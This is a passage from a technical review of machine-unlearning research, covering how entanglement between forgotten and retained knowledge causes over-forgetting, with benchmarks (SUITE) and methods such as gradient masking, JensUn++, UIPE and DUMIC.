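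Zhao and colleagues took trained image classifiers, ranked the training pictures by their distance from the overall average, and drew forget sets of 3,000 pictures from different parts of the ranking. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, the three sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Every unlearning method left the model further from a retrained network on the most entangled set than on the least entangled one. Methods that train on wrong labels did especially badly, which fits Dolgova and Stich's analysis of random labels.

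Because the network was the same each time, the three forget sets had to contain different pictures, and something other than entanglement could have made some sets harder to remove. Zhao and colleagues found that, for most methods, unlearning was also harder when the network had memorized the forget pictures, meaning that it would probably have misclassified them had they been left out of training. Sets chosen for low, medium and high memorization all had fairly high entanglement scores, which suggests that memorization and entanglement are distinct, but other differences between the pictures could still have mattered.

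### Steering biology into a few parameters

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt changed the model instead in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026). They used selective gradient masking, a training method that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed for a different purpose in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). The method refines the technique in *Gradient Routing* (2024), which blocks some gradients during training so that chosen data updates only chosen parts of a network.

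Both studies trained models with 254 million parameters on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The masking works as follows:

1. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labels the articles. About 3.7% of the tokens belong to biology articles.
2. In each of the model's 16 layers, the researchers reserve a small set of parameters for biology, namely one of the 32 attention heads (which move information between words) and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units.
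3. On a biology article, the whole model predicts the text as usual, but only the reserved parameters learn from the errors. The gradients for all the others are set to zero.
4. On a random 10% of the other articles, the reserved parameters are switched off during prediction, so the rest of the model learns to do without them.
5. On the remaining 90%, training is normal and can change everything.

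Shilov and colleagues then delete the reserved parameters, which removes most of the model's knowledge of biology. The method works well even when labels are missing. In a smaller test with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the target, the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. Once the reserved parameters begin to specialize, unlabeled text on the same subject mostly updates them too, an effect called absorption.

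Wybitul and colleagues used masking only to produce models that keep biology more or less separate from everything else. They then ran ordinary unlearning methods on these models without deleting any part of them.

### Six models and three measures

They trained six models, with masking in the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps and normal training before that. Scattering the masked steps through the run would have given poor control over how separate the biology knowledge became, because absorption would have separated it substantially even if only a small share of steps were masked.

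To check that the dial worked, they took 1,024 test passages for each pair of subject areas, averaged the model's final-layer representations over each passage and scaled the results to length 1. They then compared the two clouds of points in three ways. One is the entanglement score above. Another, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares similarity within the clouds to similarity between them:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

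where $x$ and $x'$ come from one cloud, $y$ and $y'$ from the other, and $k$ is a function that is large for nearby points. The last, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points on each line would have to move to turn one cloud into the other.

All three showed biology moving away from the retained subjects as masking increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models form two groups, one more entangled than the other. As a control, Wybitul and colleagues measured the gap between the retained subjects and three fields adjacent to biology: medicine, chemistry and earth science. This gap also grew, even though masking had treated the adjacent fields and the retained subjects alike, but it grew three to four times less than the gap between biology and the retained subjects. They suspect absorption, because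 medical articles contain a lot of unlabeled biology.

### Damage at equal forgetting

They applied three unlearning methods to every model. They combined the first, Wang, Zhou and colleagues' version of weighted gradient ascent, which gives less weight to answers the model has already forgotten, with retain training. Weight divergence regularization trains on retained articles while pushing the model's weights away from their starting values, and never uses the biology text. RMU, described earlier, scrambles the model's activations on biology text.

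For each model and method, they tried four to six settings with five random seeds each and kept the best trade-offs. At this size it is practical to train a model that has never seen the biology articles, and they used its loss on biology to decide when to stop unlearning. The table compares the models after biology loss had risen by 0.4 per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. Each figure is how many times more performance the model without masking lost than the least entangled ones, measured from each model's loss before unlearning.

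| Method | Retained subjects | Medicine, chemistry, earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 | about 4 |
| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3, error ranges overlap | same order, error ranges overlap |
| RMU | about 4 | no clear order |

The text and the unlearning methods were identical across the six models, so neither can explain the fourfold differences. This comparison gives much better evidence of a cause than a correlation across topics does.

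The RMU figure needs some caution, though, because RMU damaged the retained subjects very little in any model, about a hundred times less than weight divergence did. A fourfold reduction therefore prevents very little damage in absolute terms. The model with 20% masking also did about as well under RMU as the heavily masked ones, although its knowledge was nearly as entangled as the unmasked model's.

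The adjacent fields are the harder test because they lie closest to the target and none of the three methods protects them by training on them. Under weighted gradient ascent, the less entangled models again lost about a quarter as much. Under RMU, the curves for the six models overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues have no firm explanation. They say they cannot resolve an order among such small losses, so the models may still differ. RMU was developed for hazardous knowledge, and its forerunner CUT did its worst damage in subjects close to the target, such as virology. For a developer who plans to use RMU on hazardous knowledge, the experiment therefore leaves open the most relevant question, whether less entanglement would protect adjacent fields.

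### What else masking changes

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the training procedure, and with it possibly more than entanglement. The most likely other factor is location, because masking confines what the model learns from biology articles to a few parameters per layer. This may make it easier for an unlearning method to find and change those parameters, even if the model's representations of biology still overlap with those of other subjects. The paper treats location and entanglement as separate hypotheses, but its definition of entanglement includes shared parameters, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing a model that keeps biology in the reserved parameters but still has overlapping representations would help, if such a model can be trained.

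The models may also have learned biology to different degrees. The researchers compared increases in loss because the models' losses differed before unlearning. But a model that never learned much biology has less to forget, so a rise of 0.4 could mean that it lost a larger share of what it knew.

There is apparently only one trained model for each level of masking. The five seeds vary only the unlearning, so an oddity like the RMU result at 20% could be an accident of one training run. The experiments measure only loss on Wikipedia text, not how well the models answer questions. At 254 million parameters, the models are also about a thirtieth of the size of the 8-billion-parameter models in most of the earlier experiments. Shilov and colleagues found that larger models leaked less unlabeled knowledge into the rest of the network, but they compared only models with 8 million to 64 million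 parameters.

A more basic problem with masking as a remedy for over-forgetting is that someone has to choose the target before training begins. That rules it out for Rowling, who would make her request to a company with a finished model. Masking could conceivably be used for hazardous biology, which a developer knows about in advance, but that developer could simply delete the reserved parameters, as Shilov and colleagues did. In their Wikipedia experiment, this removed more biology than filtering out the biology articles before training. It also did less harm to adjacent fields than a stricter filter that removed medicine, chemistry and earth science as well. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to bring the biology back, compared with 50 after RMU. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

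### Separating representations after training

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, try to pull the forget set away from the rest in a model that has already finished training. For a forget example $f$, a paraphrase $f^+$ and a retained example $r$, their extra loss is

$$\ell = -2\tau \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(f, f^+) - s(f, r)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two representations, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls as the forget example moves toward its own paraphrase and away from retained material.

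Adding this loss improved existing methods, but that could have been due to the additional training signal. So Tang and Khanna trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU in two stages. They used only the retain set and the separating loss for five passes, then ran an unmodified unlearning method for ten passes without the separating loss. Their score, the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score, was 0.704 with NPO, compared with 0.654 for fifteen passes of NPO alone. With SimNPO, a variant that needs no frozen copy of the model, it was 0.771, compared with 0.734 for SimNPO alone.

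The comparison is sensible, but much of the forgetting happened in the first stage, so the gain isn't purely an effect of better separation. That stage had no forgetting loss, yet a measure of how much of the forget answers the model could still reproduce fell from 0.890 to 0.434. The combined score also doesn't show whether the model kept more or forgot more.

After four successive requests to forget news articles, a model trained with SimNPO had lost 37.1% of the knowledge it was meant to keep, while one trained with SimNPO and the separating loss had lost only 3.0%. However, the second model also forgot less of the articles at each request, which alone would protect its other knowledge.

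### Horses, mares and a limit on erasure

Entanglement can also be measured in text-to-image models. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, removed concepts such as "horse" from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They treat a concept as the region of internal activations that its prompts produce, and define its entanglement $\kappa$ as the share of that region that other concepts also occupy. They estimated $\kappa$ as the fraction of 50 target prompts whose activations were at least as close to those of a neighboring concept's prompt as two typical target prompts are to each other. The estimate was 0.81 for horse and 0.27 for castle.

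They tested thirteen erasure methods on five targets. On average, no method both removed the target from more than 90% of pictures whose prompts included it and kept more than 80% of the original accuracy on neighbors. Neighbors lost more accuracy than unrelated concepts. STEREO, the most aggressive method, left neighbors at 18% of their original accuracy and unrelated concepts at 71%. STEREO also did more damage when the target was more entangled. The lists of neighbors and the scores in the table come from the paper, and the count of neighbors that are kinds of the target was added for this report.

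| Target | Estimated $\kappa$ | Neighbors | Kinds of the target | Neighbor accuracy kept under STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 0 or 1 of 6 | 32.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 1 of 5 | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 4 of 7 | 14.7% |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 4 of 5 | 13.8% |
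| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 5 of 5 | 1.8% |

The damage follows $\kappa$ exactly, but it follows the fourth column just as well. Mares are horses and labradors are dogs, so losing them is part of the requested forgetting. Mare alone accounts for 0.78 of horse's 0.81. Donkeys and zebras also got worse after STEREO removed horses, which is over-forgetting, but the average mixes this with successful forgetting. Wang and colleagues later added five targets, including snake, tree and car. Averaged over four methods, the neighbor score fell steadily as $\kappa$ rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. As in Zhao's study, the targets varied while the model stayed the same, so the evidence is still correlational.

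They also argue that some damage is unavoidable. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces a horse after erasure, and $\gamma$ the average distance that erasure moves the activations of prompts for other concepts. The argument has three steps:

1. Every prompt that used to produce a horse must now do so with probability at most $\varepsilon$, a drop of at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
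2. Assume that moving a prompt's activations by some distance changes this probability by at most $L$ times that distance. Erasure must then move every horse prompt by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
3. A share $\kappa$ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, so their prompts move too, and

$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

With the paper's estimate of $L \approx 0.174$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, horse prompts must move by about 5.5 units. The average movement for other concepts would then be at least 4.4 units when the target is horse and 1.5 when it is castle. Perfect erasure and perfect preservation could coexist only if $\kappa$ were zero.

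The weak step is the third, which assumes that at least a share $\kappa$ of all prompts for other concepts fall in the shared region. But $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region and doesn't measure how common such prompts are. If a model had learned 64 other concepts and only horse's seven neighbors overlapped with horse, at most 7 in 64 of the other prompts, about 11%, could be affected, far below 81%. The step also assumes that the edit moves a donkey prompt as far as a horse prompt whenever the two start close together at the layer the researchers measured. An edit that takes account of the rest of the network might move the donkey prompt less.

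Even if the bound holds, it constrains how far activations move, not how bad the pictures get. Step 2 assumes that a small movement can cause only a small change in the output, which doesn't imply that a large movement must cause a large one. A model could in principle shift its activations for donkeys and still draw good donkeys, so the inequality doesn't prove that pictures of donkeys must get worse. The case for a practical limit rests on the thirteen methods, which is weaker than an impossibility proof but still worth taking seriously.

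The bound is also specific to one model, since $\kappa$ depends on how that model arranges its concepts. The estimate for castle was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in its larger successor, SDXL. Part of that difference may come from the measurement, because the estimate in v1.4 was 0.77 at an earlier stage of generating the image.

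## Benchmarks that score incomplete and excessive forgetting together

Under the bound that Wang and colleagues derived for image models, complete erasure requires some over-forgetting. If the bound also held for language models, every gain in coverage would remove some knowledge of neighbors. The toy case suggested a weaker tradeoff, because sparing the neighbor there weakened forgetting only for wordings that leaned toward the neighbor. To decide between these views, researchers have to measure incomplete and excessive forgetting on the same model after the same unlearning run. Most of the benchmarks described so far measure one in detail and the other only roughly. RippleBench, for example, has far more questions on topics around the target than on the target itself.

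Peleg and colleagues built SUITE, released in July 2026, to examine incomplete and excessive forgetting in equal detail. Its four targets are the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

### Forty-five queries for one fact

For each target, the researchers list 25 facts and ask about each in three ways. Direct questions name the topic and ask for the fact, such as "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" Reverse questions give the fact and ask for the topic, such as "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" Indirect questions leave out the name and require a step of reasoning, such as "How long into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?" Unlearning methods train on the direct and reverse questions but not the indirect ones.

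Every question has 15 variants: ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the variants for training and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the ones for testing, so a method can't succeed just by learning one model's phrasing.

The retained questions fall into 16 tiers. Tier 0 covers other facts about the thing involved in the target, such as the shuttle's first flight. The next tiers move to similar things, such as the shuttle Columbia and its own disaster, and then to other accidents and space missions. Tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test. Three further groups check for other kinds of spread:

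- same-form questions, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 meters;
- shared-word questions, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep;
- general knowledge, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

The scoring is much stricter about under-forgetting than about over-forgetting. A target fact counts as forgotten only if none of its queries reveals it. If a model leaks a fact on 2% of queries, independently each time, the chance of at least one leak over 45 queries is $1 - 0.98^{45}$, or about 60%, so the fact would probably count as remembered. Each retained fact gets a single query, and the retained score is the average over all retained facts. The test will not detect the loss of a retained fact if the loss appears only under some other wording.

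The average also gives little weight to the closest neighbors, tier 0. Peleg and colleagues' scores for each group average out to their overall score if the test has 650 retained questions per topic, 25 of them in tier 0. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model they used for most experiments answered 11 of those 25 correctly before unlearning. Losing all 11 would lower the retained score by only 1.7 points, so tier 0 should be reported separately.

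### What simpler training data leaves out

To see what SUITE's extra detail adds, the researchers cut it down to match the design of an earlier benchmark. The simpler version trains only on direct forget questions and on retained questions from the nearby tiers 1 to 5, and it tests retained knowledge on the same retained questions.

Every method did well on the Challenger disaster by that test. The models recalled between 0% and 16% of the target facts, and three methods scored far above the original model on the retained questions. NPO reached 76.5%, up from 27.7% before unlearning, so the model must have memorized answers during retain training. On new questions from the same tiers, NPO scored 20.8%, below the original model's 36.0%. Dolgova and Stich had predicted this kind of gap in their analysis of retain training.

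The table shows the same models' results on the full SUITE test, in percentages. A target fact counts as recalled if any direct, reverse or indirect question reveals it. The other columns cover only the kinds of retained question that the simpler data left out. The table adds PDU, which treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem, and JensUn, the predecessor of Peleg and colleagues' proposed method, JensUn++.

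| Method | Target facts recalled | Tier 0 | Same form | Shared word | Tiers 6–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100 | 44 | 36 | 70 | 47.6 |
| Gradient difference | 16 | 0 | 6 | 42 | 18.8 |
| NPO | 96 | 16 | 26 | 58 | 38.0 |
| PDU | 92 | 12 | 20 | 64 | 34.0 |
| RMU | 100 | 0 | 34 | 56 | 44.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 24 | 64 | 43.2 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 36 | 70 | 43.2 |

All six methods lost at least 28 points on tier 0, and four of them, including JensUn++, dropped to zero. Models unlearned with NPO, PDU and RMU still recalled more than 90% of the target facts, mostly through reverse questions. The NPO model recalled 16% of the facts when asked directly and 92% when asked in reverse.

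RMU produced the most extreme cases of both errors, and Peleg and colleagues noticed a likely reason. The model's answers broke down whenever "Challenger" was capitalized, but not when it was lowercase. This disrupted answers to Tier 0 questions, which name the shuttle, while the model could still answer reverse and indirect questions, which leave the name out. RMU appears to have tied the damage to the word without removing the model's knowledge of the accident. Ling and colleagues saw something similar when a preface about biosecurity made an RMU model fail a question about plant pigments.

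Shared words also caused errors with the other methods. When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", the JensUn++ model correctly answered L, while the other unlearned models gave wrong letters or gibberish.

### Training on the full data

The researchers then repeated the unlearning with SUITE's own training data, which adds reverse questions to the forget set and adds tier 0, same-form and shared-word questions to the retain set. It also pairs each retained question with a forget question in the same format, so that the model can't learn which answers to drop from the format alone.

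| Method | Target facts recalled, simpler data | Target facts recalled, SUITE data | Retained score, simpler data | Retained score, SUITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
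| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

With gradient difference, the model recalled less of the target and its retained score nearly doubled. PDU, JensUn and JensUn++ also improved on both measures. These results are evidence that more coverage doesn't have to mean more over-forgetting.

Peleg and colleagues write that every method except RMU improved significantly on both forgetting and retention. NPO's retained score fell by a point, but keeping it about level is still some improvement because NPO forgot far more than before. RMU failed to forget with either dataset. In a separate series of runs, raising its learning rate tenfold cut the recalled facts only to 76%, while MMLU accuracy dropped from 58.0% to 23.5%.

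Several features of the experiment make the gains look larger or more certain than they are. It covers one topic with 25 facts, so the drop from 16% to 4% is a change from four facts to one. The researchers tuned each method's settings on this same topic with SUITE data, which favors the SUITE columns. Much of the improvement in forgetting comes from adding reverse questions to the training data, and some test questions have the same form. On direct and indirect questions together, PDU improved only from 24% to 20%, and indirect questions are the only type that neither training dataset includes.

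Better training data improves the trade-off between forgetting and retention but does not remove it. When gradient difference was trained on SUITE data, raising the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ cut the share of facts recalled from 40% to zero, but also lowered the retained score from 45.8% to 39.7%.

### How JensUn++ works

JensUn++ is a refusal-based method that trains the model to match the original model's next-token probabilities on retained questions and to answer forget questions with a refusal such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." The researchers based the refusal's wording on what the original model says when asked about things that don't exist, such as the currency of an invented country.

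The loss in both cases is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ are by comparing each with their average $m$:

$$\text{JS}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence always lies between 0 and $\log 2$, so the forget loss is bounded, whereas in gradient ascent it can grow without limit. Half of the total weight goes to the first token of the answer, because a model that starts with the wrong word rarely goes on to produce the right answer.

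A model that refuses at the start of its answer may still complete the true answer if someone supplies the beginning. JensUn++ therefore also trains on refusals that interrupt the true answer. In half of the cases, the refusal comes immediately. Otherwise it follows the first $i$ tokens of the true answer, with probability proportional to $1/i$, so longer beginnings are rarer. If the answer is "73 seconds" and each word is one token, the model sees the refusal after "73" a third of the time and after "73 seconds" a sixth of the time. At every position within these answer tokens, the training target is the first word of the refusal, so the model learns to break off at any point.

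The remaining problem is balance. Early in training, the model still agrees with its original self on retained questions, so the retain loss gives almost no gradient and the forget loss dominates. Later the model refuses reliably, and the retain loss takes over. JensUn++ rescales the forget loss at each step by

$$\alpha = \frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\| + \epsilon}$$

where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to the model's raw output scores and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. This makes the two pulls about equal in size before fixed weights are applied, and in the main Llama runs those weights gave forgetting a third of the strength of retention. The rescaling switches off when either loss is almost zero. At the very start the retain loss is exactly zero, so the first steps push toward refusal at full strength.

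### The gap on the closest tier

The Challenger results show each method at the settings that suited that topic. Peleg and colleagues ran a fairer test by making models forget all four topics in sequence. They tested two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Ministral 3, and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The table gives results for the two smaller models, averaged over the topics. The Tier 0 averages cover only three topics because the researchers left that tier out for the Salem witch trials.

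| Method | Llama, target facts recalled | Llama, tier 0 | Ministral, target facts recalled | Ministral, tier 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95% | 44.0% | 88% | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference | 38% | 17.3% | 6% | 12.0% |
| NPO | 29% | 24.0% | 36% | 25.3% |
| PDU | 33% | 30.7% | 15% | 18.7% |
| JensUn | 14% | 25.3% | 4% | 24.0% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 38.7% | 3% | 29.3% |

JensUn++ did best on both errors. It also produced no gibberish on forget questions, while JensUn produced gibberish on more than 70% of them with both models. Prompts that used role-play or French and Spanish to elicit the facts raised the share recalled by at most two points for any method. The model did not relearn earlier topics as it forgot later ones, although the Llama model retained 12% of the facts about Spears, the last target.

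JensUn++ still falls short on Tier 0, where it lost 5.3 points with Llama, 9.4 with Ministral and 2.7 with Qwen. Peleg and colleagues call for more research to close this gap. Tier 0 has 25 questions on each of three topics, so the losses correspond to four, seven and two questions out of 75, too few to say whether one model is more fragile than another. Even so, Ministral lost about a quarter of what it could answer before unlearning. The overall retained score does not show most of the Tier 0 loss, since it fell by only 1.6 points for Llama and 3.0 for Ministral.

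Most of the improvement clearly came from better training data. JensUn++ had lost all of tier 0 on the Challenger topic when it trained on the simpler data. It evidently learned to refuse less broadly from examples of facts to keep that were closely related to the target, together with training to match the original model.

RWKU did not distinguish between refusing to answer questions about a neighbor and forgetting it, and SUITE may not either. For example, SUITE counts a refusal to give the year of the shuttle's first flight as a lost fact.

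### Forgetting what implies the target

SUITE's indirect questions check whether a model will reveal a fact when it isn't asked for directly. A model can still have related knowledge that leads to the fact, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that direct tests therefore overestimate unlearning.

Coverage in this wider sense requires removing some facts that nobody named. *UIPE* does so without listing them. Suppose a model must forget that a patient called John has diabetes, but it also knows that he takes insulin. If the two facts have similar gradients, the weight change $v$ that erases the diagnosis also weakens the insulin fact. In an experiment with 12 invented people, unlearning only the target facts did weaken the related ones, but the effect stopped growing after about eight passes through the data. The researchers' explanation is that once the model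 has lost the target, its gradient no longer indicates where the related knowledge sits. They therefore stop there and extend the whole change that training has already made:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + (1 + \alpha)\, v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the model moves twice as far from its original weights in the same direction. This reduced its recall of both target and related facts and slightly lowered its TruthfulQA score.

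This approach cannot distinguish a fact that implies the target from one that merely resembles it. Under the one-step formula, extending the change multiplies its effect on every question by $1 + \alpha$, including questions about neighbors. This weakens the insulin fact and any other fact whose gradient overlaps with that of the diagnosis. The researchers apply this process deliberately and describe it as deeper forgetting, but other studies count it as over-forgetting.

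When the researchers applied larger values of $\alpha$ to gradient ascent on TOFU, the forgetting score rose at first and then fell. The score compares the model with one retrained without the deleted authors, so it can fall when a model forgets too much, which the researchers suspect happened here. Extending the change improved the balance between forgetting and utility in most cases when the forget set was 1% or 5% of the data, but the benefit shrank at 10%. They tested only Llama-2-7B, and TOFU's invented authors have no linked neighbors, so the tests could not show whether extending the change harms linked entities.

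### Cutting the supporting paths

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* chooses the extra facts explicitly. Its method, DUMIC, is meant for cases such as the Harry Potter characters Ron and Ginny Weasley. To make a model forget that they are siblings, one must also stop it from working this out from their parents. The method has three stages:

1. **Search.** Starting from Ron, the method asks the model for related facts and follows them toward Ginny. It also reads candidate names from the model's internal activations, since the model may know a connection that it doesn't mention.
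2. **Select.** A language model discards chains of facts that don't actually imply the target. The method then keeps only facts that the model under test knows with enough confidence.
3. **Sever.** From the remaining chains, the method picks the cheapest set of facts that breaks every one of them. The cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it, so the choice favors facts it holds weakly.

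Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to Arthur being Ron's father, 0.8 to Arthur being Ginny's father, 0.95 to Molly being Ron's mother and 0.7 to Molly being Ginny's mother. Two chains of facts connect the siblings, one through each parent. Removing all four facts carries a penalty of 3.35, the sum of their confidences. Removing only the two facts about Ginny's parents breaks both chains for a penalty of 1.5, and the model can keep the facts about Ron's parents.

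The experiments used Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, which are larger than almost all the models in the studies above. The researchers chose 100 facts about Harry Potter characters, favoring those with the most supporting chains. For each chain, they take the lowest confidence of any fact on it, $C$, and score how far unlearning reduced it:

$$s = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

If the model gets any fact on the chain wrong, $s$ is 1. To measure local preservation, they ask about 30 facts within three links of each target and count how often the model gives the same answer as before unlearning. Each table cell gives the average chain score before the slash and local preservation after it. Local preservation is 1 for the original model.

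| Model and method | Target only | Target and all supporting facts | Target and cheapest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NPO | 0.794 / 0.889 | 0.965 / 0.647 | 0.926 / 0.777 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain training | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.883 / 0.891 |
| Gemma, NPO | 0.568 / 0.897 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.700 / 0.900 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain training | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.999 / 0.196 | 0.583 / 0.844 |

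Removing every supporting fact did the most damage. With NPO, Gemma changed its answer to every neighboring question, and its score on a set of reasoning tasks fell to zero, yet its MMLU accuracy dropped only from 76.0% to 73.2%. Its perfect chain score is therefore weak evidence of careful forgetting, since a model that answers every Harry Potter question wrongly gets 1.000 by definition.

In all ten combinations of model and method that the researchers tested, the minimum cut broke more chains than target-only unlearning and preserved more neighbors than removing all supporting facts. But it preserved fewer neighbors than target-only unlearning in seven of the ten, including all five on Qwen. With plain NPO on Qwen, its chain score was 0.13 higher than that of target-only unlearning and its local preservation was 0.11 lower. These results suggest that unlearning more facts usually damages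 more neighbors, and that choosing the facts carefully reduces the damage.

The local measure misses part of that damage because it excludes the supporting facts, so a model's score doesn't drop if it forgets who Ginny's parents are. Under the deep standard this is correct, since the model had to forget one of those facts to safely forget the sibling relationship. But a reader of the books who asks about Ginny's father would see it as over-forgetting.

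The method also depends on finding the chains. Its search on Gemma kept 1,376 valid chains, compared with 2,794 in a reference graph that the researchers built from the novels. As the number of targets rose from 50 to 200, the average chain score fell from 0.99 to 0.73. The researchers suggest that the search missed more of the chains for the added targets.

### Wider coverage from the model's own memory

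DUMIC prompts the model for the information it has learned about a target before removing that information. *From Anchors to Supervision* applies the same idea to all of the information a model has learned about a person. Someone who wants to be forgotten supplies only a name, and the method gets the rest from the model, so the person doesn't have to give a company a file of private facts to delete.

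The procedure queries the model about the target person ten times and keeps the names and events that appear in at least a fifth of the answers. It then queries the model about each of these in connection with the target. From the resulting network, it generates forget questions, whose answer is the target, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014. It also generates neighbor questions, whose answers are other people the model linked to the target, such as Ed Sheeran.

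One experiment on Llama-2-7B varied how much of the target the forget set had to cover. The researchers normally required at least 90% coverage. When they lowered this threshold, forgetting became weaker, while scores on the target's neighbors stayed about the same.

The same paper's comparison of forget data sources is less encouraging. On RWKU questions, the model scored 67.8 on the targets and 69.0 on their neighbors before unlearning. With gradient difference, these scores fell to 52.6 and 64.5 using forget data from the RWKU benchmark, and to 48.6 and 58.4 using the model's own forget data. The model's own data therefore lowered the target score by four more points, but also lowered the neighbor score by about six more. These figures cover only eight people, and the two forget sets differ in more than coverage, which may be why the paper's two results conflict. Extending a forget set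 to material the model already associates with the target may do less harm than simply using a more aggressive set.

The study also tested neighbor questions in place of generic Wikipedia text as retain data. This raised the neighbor score from 56.4 to 58.4 with gradient difference and from 60.3 to 61.6 with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. In both cases, the change recovered about 15% of the loss in neighbor score and weakened forgetting by half a point or less. The effect is small but in the same direction as in Chang and Lee and in *What Should LLMs Forget*.

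The researchers also had GPT-4 label the questions in their forget set as factually right or wrong, then varied the share of right ones from 0% to 100%, and forgetting hardly changed. A forget set full of false claims about a person apparently works about as well as an accurate one, so the training probably suppresses a broad pattern of talking about that person rather than separate facts. That would help explain why the model also forgets other facts phrased in the same pattern.

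### One similarity structure or several

If a single pattern of similarity inside the model determined what unlearning damages, every method would harm neighbors in the same order and differ only in how much. SUITE's results on the Challenger disaster fit this for the tier closest to the target. All six methods damaged tier 0 most, and it shares an entity, a name and much of its context with the target.

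Beyond tier 0, the order of damage depends on the method. Gradient difference removed 83% of the original score on same-form questions and 40% on shared-word questions, while RMU removed 6% and 20%. These results come from one topic and from 50 to 100 questions per group, so small differences mean little. The contrast between the two methods is large enough to take seriously, and it fits how they work, since gradient difference acts on the probability of answers and RMU acts on activations that certain words trigger. Chang and Lee found the greatest damage on same-form questions, but they had no group as close to the target as tier 0, and they didn't test RMU. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) found that entanglement also predicts which target facts resurface after unlearning, though the direction of the effect reversed between the two methods it tested.

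RippleBench's gap between failed exam items and well-answered close neighbors is also hard to explain with a single smooth relationship between similarity and damage. DUMIC follows logical links, which are another kind of closeness. Facts about Ginny's parents matter for the target because of what they imply, whether or not their gradients resemble the target's. Similarity therefore seems useful for predicting where damage will probably fall, but a developer can't expect one kind of similarity to predict the damage from every method.

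Training data can separate incomplete from excessive forgetting to the extent that its examples mark the boundary between what to forget and what to keep. SUITE shows that this boundary can carry over to new questions. On tiers 11 to 15, which the training data did not cover, JensUn++ lost 2.6 points with Llama and 5.8 with Ministral, compared with 2.4 and 3.5 on tiers 1 to 10. Gradient difference, trained on the same examples, lost 20.2 points on tiers 11 to 15 with Ministral, so the result also depended on the loss function and settings.

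Training examples can't resolve the conflict when a fact the model should keep implies one it should forget. SUITE avoids this conflict by assigning every question to either the "forget" or the "keep" side, and DUMIC resolves it by giving up the supporting facts whose loss it scores as least harmful. If a request requires the model to forget that Ron and Ginny are siblings but remember who both children's parents are, no training set can satisfy it, and the requester has to decide which fact to give up.
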